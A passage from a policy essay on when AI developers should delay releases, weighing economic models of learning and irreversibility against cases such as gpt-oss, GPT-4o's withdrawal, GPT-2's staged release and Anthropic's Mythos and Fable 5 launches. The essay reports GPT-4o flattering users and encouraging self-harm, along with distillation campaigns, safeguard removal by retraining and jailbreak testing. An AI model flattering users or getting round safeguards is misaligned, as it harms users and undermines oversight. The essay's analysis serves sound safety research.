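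Wallace and colleagues also compared the model with what attackers could already download. They gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have no meaningful remedy after release. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss. Two of these models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing. Before that, SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluated the model for OpenAI, had found the retrained version generally stronger than DeepSeek's best open model. The case for release therefore improved during testing partly because other developers had released comparable models, which did not show that gpt-oss itself was safe.

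OpenAI also asked outside experts to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the experts labelled highly urgent.

On 5 August, 25 days after the second announcement, the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, *Fortune*, 2025). Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the decision.

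The delay was a real postponement because it included tests whose results could have prevented the release. The two documents don't separate these tests from earlier ones, so it is hard to tell what the 25 days added. The researchers also didn't retrain the rival models in the same way, so they underestimated how dangerous those models already were, and a better-equipped attacker might make gpt-oss more dangerous than they did.

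Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with existing models. If every developer asks only whether its model adds much to what is already available, a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release looking decisive. Nobody can recall the released copies, so the steps can't be reversed once their combined effect becomes alarming.

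### Hosted access

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model available through ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company restored the previous version about a week later. Casper and colleagues add that outside evaluators had found the update encouraging self-harm. Users did not have to install anything and could not keep the faulty version. A provider can also suspend a whole model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. But the GPT-4o rollback could not undo conversations that had already taken place, or anything people had done because of them.

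#### The removal and return of GPT-4o

A few months later, OpenAI found that withdrawing a model can be technically easy but hard to sustain. On 7 August 2025 it introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that accounts lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5.

Many users objected to losing GPT-4o, and some had come to rely on it for more than work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that OpenAI also lost subscribers. Altman promised on 8 August to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August every paying user had it again, along with a promise of "plenty of notice"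 before any future removal.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for reasons other than danger, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what would happen in an emergency. Users might accept a sudden loss more readily if they knew the model was dangerous. But OpenAI had full control of the model and still reversed its decision within days, because so many users depended on it. A provider with ambiguous evidence of danger would face the same pressure, and might wait for stronger evidence while the harm continued.

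Withdrawing GPT-4o became less disruptive with time. OpenAI (2026) says that some users had needed longer to move their projects to another model, and that it had since built what they liked about GPT-4o into later models. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day, and outside software could continue to use it.

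A provider can't retire a dangerous model gradually, because the harm would continue throughout the notice period. If it thinks it may have to withdraw a model suddenly, it has to keep users' dependence on that model low from the start, for instance by offering access as an explicit trial and keeping an older model running alongside.

#### What withdrawal leaves behind

Users also keep whatever the model has already given them. If an attacker used the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write code to exploit that flaw, the attacker still has both after the provider closes the account, and can use them until the hospital fixes the flaw.

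A model's answers can also help to train another model. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to the company, the three developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and collected more than 16 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Withdrawing the new model a week after launch would have been too late to prevent that.

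Distillation, which trains a second model on the outputs of the first, can make a hosted release partly irreversible. If the second model's developer publishes its weights, nobody can recall the copies, which retain some of the original capability. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the original safeguards would carry over.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it presents these findings as support for export controls it favours. But OpenAI has made a similar complaint. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

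It is less clear how much of a capability survives distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found distillation in mainstream industrial use. According to the review, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems. That limits the loss if the danger comes from a broad combination of abilities, but a smaller system may be enough if the danger comes from one narrow skill.

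Finally, a release proves that the capability exists, and withdrawing the model cannot undo that. Rivals who doubted that a model could find software flaws so quickly now know that it can, and they can plan their research and spending accordingly. But publishing the test results of a withheld model reveals the same fact, so this counts against release only if the developer would otherwise have kept the capability secret.

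### Vetted access

A developer that releases a model only to a small group of vetted users knows who has it and can expect less misuse and less dependence on it. How much of the release the developer can undo depends mainly on where the model runs. It can cut off users of a hosted model at any time, but if they have copies of the weights, it has to trust every user to delete them. A single leak can make the weights public, as happened with Stable Diffusion.

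Impostors may also get through the vetting. Anthropic says that people who set up fraudulent accounts most commonly exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, and that it has tightened verification for all three. A defender-first window would depend on a similar security research programme, and the capability it offered would make fraud more tempting.

Even honest recipients can leak knowledge. A security team that uses the model to search for flaws will build up a list of flaws it hasn't fixed yet, and a thief who gets the list doesn't need the model to find them.

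Weights can also be stolen from the developer, whether or not it has released anything. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat protecting weights from terrorists and other rogue actors as part of nonproliferation, like guarding the materials for weapons of mass destruction. A stolen copy is as permanent as a downloaded one, and although fewer people have it at first, they may be the people most likely to misuse it.

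Weak security makes withholding less worthwhile, since the developer gives up benefits and may lose control of the copies anyway. Commey's model includes a one-time loss under controlled access for events such as a break-in at the provider. He varied this loss and twelve other quantities across a wide set of simulated cases. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.8 percent of cases where the loss was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7 percent where it was in the highest quarter. These shares depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. The model leaves out leaks by the selected defenders, which makes a defender-first window look better than it would be in practice.

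### Comparing the forms of access

The table sets out what would remain if a developer discovered a danger after release and did everything it could to withdraw the capability.

| Form of access | Copies | Knowledge | Harm | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Permanent and beyond repair | Permanent, and anyone can study the model | Past harm stays, and more can follow | Products keep running, because nobody can switch the model off |
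| Hosted access for the public | None outside the provider, unless stolen | Outputs remain, and other models may have learned from them | Past harm stays, but withdrawal limits what follows | Can make withdrawal costly, as with GPT-4o |
| Vetted access, recipients hold the file | Retrievable only if every recipient cooperates, permanent after a leak | Findings remain with a few recipients, unless they leak | Limited at first, as with open weights after a leak | Few users, who may rely on it heavily |
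| Vetted access, hosted by the developer | None outside the developer, unless stolen | Findings remain with a few recipients, unless they leak | Probably the least | Few users, who may rely on it heavily |

A developer cannot undo harm that has already happened, whatever form of access it gave. The forms differ mainly in whether more harm can follow, which depends above all on whether other people have copies of the model. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for open weights, where *L* is close to 20 in the standard example unless the effect of the release fades quickly. The argument weakens as withdrawal becomes more effective, and it fails for a hosted model if *L* is below 11 and users would reveal the danger as quickly as further tests would.

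Staged release makes use of this difference by giving people some of the benefits through hosted access while the developer holds back the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release because it lets developers change their plans before publishing the weights if they notice unexpected uses. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, also supports a tiered approach that allows access where it is safe and otherwise defers release.

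The ability to withdraw a model does not help, however, if it does irreversible harm before the provider reacts. The formula with *L* took the harm in the first period as 30. Suppose instead that withdrawal works perfectly, so that *L* = 0, but a dangerous capability would cause 60 units of harm in the first period. Releasing now is then worth

10 − 0.25 × 60 + 6.75 = 1.75,

while waiting is worth 6.75. Waiting becomes the better choice once the harm before withdrawal exceeds 40.

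How much harm misuse causes before the provider withdraws access depends on the kind of misuse and how soon the provider notices it. If criminals use a model to run thousands of small frauds, a provider that reacts within days can prevent most of the damage. If a single use could shut down a power grid or help someone start an epidemic, the provider may not learn of the danger until the disaster has happened. For such capabilities, the case for waiting can be almost as strong with hosted access as with open weights, unless the provider's filters and checks on users can stop the first attempt.

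## Whether waiting or use teaches more about the danger

The argument's second premise is that the developer will learn something by waiting that could change its decision. In the standard example, the developer learned after one period of waiting whether the capability was dangerous, although nobody outside the company had used it. Economists who model the adoption of AI disagree about whether learning works that way. A developer can learn while it withholds the capability if evidence of danger emerges with time and research. But if harm shows only in use, the developer learns nothing by waiting, and the value of waiting in the standard example falls from 6.75 to 2.25.

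### Learning that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses. They call the moment when this becomes apparent a disaster. Each sector using the new technology at that moment has some probability of being unable to switch back. Only the sectors that can't switch back suffer the damage, which is permanent. Their example is secondary schools that can't get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

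Let *p* be the probability that the technology is harmful, and λ the rate at which the disaster would strike if so. At λ = 0.05 a year, a harmful technology would take 20 years on average to give itself away. Each year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence that none is coming, and belief in the disaster falls:

rate of change of *p* = −λ*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* starts at 20 percent, it falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year. It is 8.4 percent after 20 quiet years and 3.3 percent after 40. The equation does not include the number of sectors using the technology, so society learns at the same speed whether every sector has adopted it or none has.

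A planner who cares only about expected value then decides sector by sector. The benefit of using the new technology now is the extra output. The cost is the risk that the disaster strikes while the sector is using it. Write *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ for the quality of the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ for their growth rates, ρ for the discount rate and η for the probability that a sector cannot switch back. Let α measure how well the new technology suits the sector, and *h* the damage after a disaster per unit of the technology's quality. The sector should adopt if

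α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *p*λη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*h* − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the gain in output. The square bracket is everything a trapped sector loses from then on, which is the output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the output of the new one. The planner multiplies this by the chance that the disaster arrives now (*p*λ) and the chance of being trapped (η). As time passes, *p* falls and the new technology's output grows relative to the old one's, so more sectors meet the condition, starting with the least dangerous.

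Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), the working-paper version of the same article, put numbers into the formula. They start *p* at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser misuses. If a disaster occurs, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 percent, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the two technologies start equally good. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

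In year 20 of that path, the new technology produces about 13 percent more than the old one. In a sector where damage would equal output, the expected loss is about 11 percent of the old technology's output, so under the formula the sector should switch. Where damage would be five times output, the expected loss is about 78 percent, and the sector should wait.

If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, partly because its damage grows along with its capability, so the damage to a trapped sector rises each year. Because the formula divides the net damage by ρ − *g*ₙ, the loss from being trapped is about 71 times the current year's net damage at 2.6 percent growth and 500 times at 3.8 percent. Faster growth also places more of the technology's benefits further in the future,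 so a short delay forgoes only a small part of them.

Faster growth postpones adoption only in the more dangerous sectors. By the same formula, the first sector should adopt after about 9 years with the fast technology and about 18 with the slow one, because the fast one becomes worth having sooner.

The result depends on assuming that damage grows in proportion to capability and that it exceeds the benefit in the sectors concerned. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman drop each assumption in turn and find that faster growth favours faster adoption when damages are fixed in size or smaller than output. They think proportional damage is the more natural assumption for AI, because a model that writes better also writes better disinformation. That also seems right for a model that finds software flaws, but the benefit to defenders grows too, and it is less obvious that the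 damage would exceed that benefit.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. The figures also depend a good deal on how much better the new technology is at the start, since waiting loses little if it begins no better than the old one. If the slower-growing technology began 50 percent better, then under the formula some sectors would adopt it at once and all of them would have adopted it after about 29 years.

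Adoption is also easier to reverse in the model than in the standard example. A sector can drop the new technology at any time before the disaster strikes, which is closer to hosted access than to open weights. The case for delay would be stronger for open weights, provided that knowledge of the danger does come with time.

### Learning that comes only with use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to that condition. He calls learning that doesn't require adoption "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can discover the harm only by using the technology.

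His model has two periods and the same elements as the standard example, except that the decision maker can release the capability to only some users. Let *x* be the share of users who get access in the first period. If the capability is dangerous, the probability that this becomes known before the second period is also *x*, so it is 50% if half the users have access and zero if nobody does.

Suppose first that a release is fully reversible. Full release in the first period then settles the question, and the developer continues only if the capability is safe. Its expected value is

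*b* − *pd* + δ(1 − *p*)*b*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*). In the standard example that is 19/39, or about 0.49. Without learning, the limit was *b*/*d*, or 0.33. Between those limits, the developer should release a capability that it expects to do net harm in the first period, because of what it will find out. At *p* = 0.4, it loses 2 on average in the first period and gains 5.4 in the second. If it waited, it would learn nothing, and it would have no better reason to release next period than it has today.

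If release is irreversible, the share *x* stays in circulation whatever happens. In the second period the developer releases the rest, unless the danger has shown itself. For an optimistic developer, one with *p* below *b*/*d*, the expected value is

(*x* + δ)(*b* − *pd*) + δ*p*(*d* − *b*) × *x*(1 − *x*),

or 2.25 + 2.5*x* + 4.5*x*(1 − *x*) in the standard example. The last term is the value of learning. In it, *x* is the chance that use exposes a danger, and 1 − *x* is the share still held back, which is all that the discovery can save. A developer that releases nothing finds nothing, and one that releases everything has nothing left to protect.

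The best first step is to release a fraction *x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *pd*)/(2δ*p*(*d* − *b*)), or about 78 percent. This is worth 4.97, slightly more than full release (4.75) and far more than no release (2.25).

A pessimistic developer may also have reason to make a partial release, even if it can't be reversed. At *p* = 0.35, full release has a negative expected value, and a developer that learned nothing would never release. But a first step of 46 percent is worth about 0.9, because if no danger shows up, the developer can expand the release with more confidence. A first step is worthwhile only up to a *p* of about 0.375.

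The thresholds in Gans's manuscript, a draft for peer review, do not follow from the payoffs he states. One threshold has a minus sign where the algebra gives a plus. The figures above come directly from his payoffs.

The same model can also represent learning in a laboratory, which detects a danger with a fixed probability *q* regardless of what the developer releases. The table compares the four cases for the first period of the standard example.

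| | Learning by use | Learning in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Release is reversible | Release fully if *p* is below 0.49, instead of 0.33 | Learning makes no difference: release if *p* is below 0.33 |
| Release is irreversible, *p* = 0.25 | Release 78 percent, instead of everything | Release nothing if *q* is above 5/9, otherwise everything |
| Release is irreversible, *p* = 0.35 | Release 46 percent, instead of nothing | Learning makes no difference: release nothing yet |

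Only one of these cases supports a pause that the developer would not have chosen anyway. It is the one the original argument for waiting describes, in which the developer is optimistic, the release is irreversible, and the laboratory is good enough.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper it published, concludes that real-world learning turns the precautionary argument "on its head" and leaves no reason to delay. That conclusion is stronger than the model supports, because an optimistic developer that cannot recall what it releases should still release less than it would if it expected to learn nothing. However, the reduction is only to 78 percent, which is far short of a pause.

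This compromise is mostly unavailable for open weights, because a developer can't publish 78 percent of a file. If it must publish everything or nothing, and can learn only from use, it should publish at once, which is worth 4.75, rather than wait, which is worth 2.25. With a staged release, the developer can learn from hosted use before it publishes the weights. But hosted use won't reveal every danger. Hosted users can't remove the safeguards by retraining the model, so their behaviour is little evidence of what people would do with a version that had none.

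### How much a small release can teach

Gans assumes that learning rises in proportion to use, so small trials add almost nothing. In the standard example, giving access to 5 percent of users first would be worth 2.59, hardly more than waiting without learning anything. If those users would expose a danger nine times in ten, the same trial would be worth 6.22, more than any other option except waiting for results from a nearly perfect laboratory. Whether to run a small trial therefore depends largely on how fast learning levels off as the number of users grows.

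Environmental economists addressed this question in the 1980s. Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information comes with time alone. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) reports that Miller and Lad, and separately Freeman, showed in 1984 that if only development can bring information, it is best to develop at least a small part of the land. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. Attanasi and Montesano find it more plausible that information increases with the scale of development. An oil company, for example, is more likely to learn whether there is oil if it drills deeper.

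In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, another 2024 piece, Gans recommends running small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing. The advice is sensible if learning levels off quickly, but his formal model does not support it.

For AI, whether waiting or use teaches more about the danger probably depends on how common the harm is among users. A fault that affects one conversation in a hundred will show up in any pilot. But if one user in 10,000 would seriously misuse the capability, a pilot with 1,000 randomly chosen users has less than a 10 percent chance of including such a person, while a release to 50,000 would almost certainly include several. Developers also vet pilot users, which keeps out the people likely to misuse the capability. They can therefore learn a great deal from a defender-first window about how useful the capability is to defenders, but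 almost nothing about how many attackers would want it.

A developer can also learn from a laboratory and from use at the same time. Attanasi and Montesano call the extra value of information that comes through use, on top of what comes with time, the testing value. In the standard example, suppose that a laboratory detects a danger half the time, and that use then exposes what the laboratory missed with a probability equal to the share released. With the laboratory alone, the developer should release everything at once, which is worth 4.75. With both, it should release 56 percent, which is worth 5.19. The testing value is therefore 0.44, compared with 0.22 without the laboratory (4.97 minus 4.75).

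Attanasi and Montesano also find, surprisingly, that learning by waiting makes learning by use more valuable. Holding back part of a release has value only if the developer later learns something it can act on, and laboratory work provides more of that information. But if the laboratory would detect more than about 78 percent of dangers, the developer should release nothing until the results are in.

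Other economists have built both kinds of learning into proposals for regulation. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a trial in a controlled setting, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology with some side effects that appear only after both enough use and enough time, and derive a cap on how fast it may spread.

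Learning by waiting may also be learning from somebody else's use. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is often true for a single developer, because it can watch what happens to its rivals' models. But if all developers hold back a capability, there will be no use to learn from. Gans notes that countries can learn from each other's adoption in this way, and that when lessons benefit others, too few people usually produce them. So a developer that counts on learning by waiting should be able to say where the evidence will come from. If it will come from a rival's users, waiting has only moved the risk to the rival's release, and the developer may no longer be able to prevent access to the capability.

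### When the prospect of knowing more favours less caution

A developer that will certainly know more next year does not always have a reason to be more careful this year. Suppose releasing a capability now brings a one-off gain of 3. With probability 0.4, the release will also cause a harm of 20 in the next period, unless somebody first spends 6 to replace the vulnerable systems. The discount factor is 0.9, as before.

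If nobody will know by then whether the harm is coming, the cheapest response is to replace the systems regardless. That costs 5.4 in present value, more than the gain of 3, so the developer should not release. If research will settle the question in time, the systems need replacing only if the danger is real, which lowers the expected cost to 2.16. Release then has a net value of 0.84, so the developer should release. The prospect of better information changes the decision because it lowers the expected cost of dealing with the consequences.

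Larry Epstein gave a general condition for the direction of this effect in 1980. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, restate it for a substance that people consume now and that may prove harmful later. The condition depends on how a little more consumption today changes expected welfare tomorrow. If that change is worse when people will know the truth tomorrow than when they will still be guessing, better information favours consuming less today, and if it is better, consuming more. For better information to favour consuming less, the change in welfare has to be a concave function of the probabilities people assign to the possible harms. A concave function curves downwards, so its average over the sharper beliefs that good research produces is lower than its value at today's vaguer belief.

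The standard example passes this test for caution. If the developer will still be guessing in the second period, releasing now does not change that period's value, because it would release then anyway. If it will know the truth by then, releasing now lowers the value from 6.75 to 2.25. In the example with the vulnerable systems, information has the opposite effect and reduces the later loss caused by release from 5.4 to 2.16.

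Epstein's condition is hard to apply because checking it requires solving the later decision first. Gollier and colleagues therefore looked for a condition on people's attitudes to risk. In their model, people consume a free but possibly toxic good over two periods, and learn more about its toxicity from research in between. The damage depends on their total consumption. Better information lets people postpone sacrifices until they know whether they are necessary. But people who plan to adapt to the findings may take larger risks later, which is a reason to cut back now.

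Gollier and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only if "prudence is larger than twice absolute risk aversion". Prudence here means the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. For the preferences that economists use most often, in which attitudes to risk depend on proportional gains and losses, the condition holds only for people who would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption. People who would refuse that gamble should consume more of the suspect good today if they expect research findings tomorrow. Because they will be able to adapt to the findings, they expect to be better off later and see less need to sacrifice now.

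Many people would refuse such a gamble. Gollier and colleagues call their condition restrictive but plausible, and find that adding an irreversibility constraint hardly changes it. In a separate book chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty has "a weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh the irreversibility effect.

The calculations for the standard example still hold despite this result, because in that example the developer cares only about expected value and an early release affects the future by removing a choice. Publishing weights is close to this case. The result matters more for harms that build up with use and that people can partly offset later, such as stolen personal data or dependence on a product. For those harms, a developer that expects good information soon might reasonably release more now.

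### What a laboratory can find out

Whether premise 2 holds for a particular capability depends on what the developer doesn't know. The developer may be unsure what the model can do, how many people would misuse it, how quickly defenders would respond, or how schools, courts and banks would change because of it. All of these uncertainties are part of *p*, but a laboratory can resolve only some of them.

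Laboratory tests are best at measuring how well a model does a defined task. A tester can give a model programs with known flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds, or retrain an open-weight model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure the result. Neither test requires giving anyone outside the company access. Gans expects laboratory learning to work where the process under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory. His examples are drugs, medical treatments and building codes, where approval before use is routine.

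He is more doubtful where AI interacts with human behaviour. People respond in different ways, and a laboratory study may measure only a technology's direct effect and miss what happens once everyone has adjusted to it. For example, generative AI may discourage students at first by making them harder to assess, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A laboratory study might then delay a harmless technology. It might also approve a social media algorithm that looks innocuous in a short trial but changes behaviour once everyone uses it.

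How many people would misuse a capability is one of these harder questions. A test can show that a model writes working attack code, but not how many criminals would bother to use it or whether they already have something as good. How much time defenders need, which Commey also lists as unmeasured, is another such question. Surveys, criminal records and experience with earlier models can narrow the range of answers, but the developer will rarely get a clear one without exposing the capability to real use.

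Even perfect laboratory tests can't resolve uncertainty about how people will behave. Suppose that of the 25 percentage points of danger in the standard example, 15 come from skills that tests could reveal and 10 from behaviour that only use could reveal. A perfect laboratory would then detect 60 percent of dangers, and waiting for it would be worth 4.95, barely more than the 4.75 from releasing now. If the split were 12 and 13, a perfect laboratory would detect only 48 percent, and releasing now would be better than waiting.

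The balance between what laboratory tests and use can teach changes when the harm is so large that nobody could learn from it in time. If the first sign of danger is an engineered epidemic, the value of learning in Gans's model is close to zero, and his argument for early release fails even for a hosted model.

Years without a catastrophe also reveal little about the danger. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a capability is dangerous, and that a dangerous capability has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. One year without a catastrophe lowers the chance that the capability is dangerous only to 24 percent. After 20 such years, it is still about 11 percent. The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model can tolerate such slow learning because most sectors avoid exposure to the harm in the meantime, but nobody can opt out of exposure to an epidemic. Acemoglu and Lensman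 also note that the way they weigh output against damage may not suit existential risk.

But for harms of this kind, testers can learn more of what they need to know in the laboratory. One capable group may be enough to cause great harm with a pathogen, so among hundreds of millions of users, the exact number who would try matters less than it does for ordinary fraud, where the total damage depends on how many people commit it. The main uncertainty is whether the model would give such a group the help it lacks. Testers can study much of this before release by measuring how far the model gets a novice through the separate steps, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones.

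If no such test exists and using the capability would reveal the danger too late, a developer learns nothing about the danger by waiting, and premise 2 fails. A developer that still withholds the capability needs one of the other reasons, and it cannot promise that the answer will be clearer next year.

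## What developers learned from actual delays

Some developers have held back a capability they thought dangerous and released it later. What they learned in the meantime can be used to check premise 2. The relevant questions in each case are what the developer was unsure of, whether information about it arrived early enough to change the decision, and whether that information came from waiting or from limited use.

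### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs on most subjects. It published only a much smaller version. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

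OpenAI already knew what the model could do. In May it listed the factors it was weighing, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, how soon others would build and publish something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already public. It said it was still uncertain about some of them. Most of these factors depend on how people behave, which is hard to learn from laboratory tests.

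The company published the model in four sizes:

- 124 million parameters in February
- 355 million in May
- 774 million in August
- 1.5 billion in November, 264 days after the announcement by Commey's count

(OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower figures for the first three.) From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research. Publishing smaller models first is a partial release of open weights. It gave the public a weaker version of the capability and let OpenAI watch what happened. But a small model's record is a good guide to a larger one only if the larger model does the same kinds of things better.

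In August, OpenAI reported a study by Cornell University researchers in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version in the same post in which it said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

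Detectors also fell short of the accuracy of at least 99.9 percent that OpenAI thought they would need. Existing methods reached the low to mid 90s, and by November OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of text from the largest model. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, then on a site where one post in a hundred was machine-written, it would wrongly flag about five human posts for every machine-written post it caught.

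One of the November findings in favour of release came from another Cornell survey, in which readers scored the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version published in August and 6.07 for the one published in May. OpenAI concluded that the largest model added little to the August version, and said this made it more inclined to release it. This reasoning has the same weakness as the comparison OpenAI made for gpt-oss six years later, because each release can look like a small step from the one before.

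The other favourable finding was that OpenAI's monitoring had turned up discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases of misuse. OpenAI added that it could not know of every threat. The finding is more reassuring if the monitoring was likely to notice misuse. If someone starts with a 25 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and the monitoring had an even chance of noticing misuse if it was, nine months without any detected misuse lower that to about 14 percent. An even chance may be generous, because someone who wrote fake reviews with GPT-2 and kept quiet about it would have been hard to spot.

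OpenAI went ahead with the release even though its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that they could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist causes.

In August OpenAI said that it planned to publish the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. Because the plan could change, this was a real postponement. But the post didn't specify what level of credibility or misuse would be too high, and OpenAI went ahead even though its partners had demonstrated misuse and detection remained unreliable. The evidence seems to have shaped the company's explanation of the final step more visibly than the decision itself.

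Other developers had also weakened the case for holding back. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and between August and November others released larger models. OpenAI acknowledged this but kept to its timetable to give the field an example of a complete staged release. That was a reasonable aim, but it does not count towards the option value of the last few months, which depends on learning whether GPT-2 was dangerous.

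*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's technical report on the episode, describes the staged release as a way to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Most of what the company learned about its full-size model came from research done before the public had it. The work on extremist propaganda and on credibility required partners with expertise and access to the model, but not a public release.

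### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's delay in 2026 was different because the danger was already evident. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the system card, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic gives the large increase in capability as the reason for not making the model generally available.

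The company instead gave it to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

Outside evidence also indicated that the capability was real. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic paper on release timing, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Anthropic was unsure how much defenders could do with a head start and whether any safeguard would be strong enough for a public version, not whether the model was dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company initially thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

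#### What the first partners found

Developers answered part of the question about defenders within weeks of limited use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 says that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in widely used software. Landolt and colleagues add that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release.

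The more useful lesson was that the slow part of software security had shifted from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them and getting repairs written. Developers could not have learned in a laboratory how quickly dozens of organisations, and the volunteers who maintain much of the software they rely on, would get through a backlog of real flaws. This learning by use required only about 50 users.

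The finding supported a long head start. Anthropic explains that people who find a flaw conventionally publish it 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a fix is available if that is sooner, so that users have time to update. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the 90 days ran until 6 July. Anthropic released a public version of the model on 9 June, 63 days after that report.

#### The release of 9 June

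The release does not look premature once one considers that Anthropic launched two products from the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block hacking and sensitive biology. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted defenders and infrastructure providers. Defenders therefore kept their head start with the most dangerous capability, while everyone else could use the model for ordinary programming and office work.

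Anthropic had changed the safeguards but was no less worried about the capability. It still described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of people working on safeguards. It mainly added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like harmful security work. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

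Much of the delay was therefore preparation, but Anthropic also needed to know whether the preparation had worked. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour at once. If they had found an easy one, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to keep waiting. This is the clearest case in the record of a developer learning something before public release that bore directly on whether to release.

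The testing addressed a narrower question than the one in the standard example, though. The testers learned how hard it was for a limited number of people using known methods to defeat the safeguards. Hundreds of millions of users might still find a way the testers missed, and Anthropic said at launch that it expected some jailbreaks.

#### The 18-day suspension

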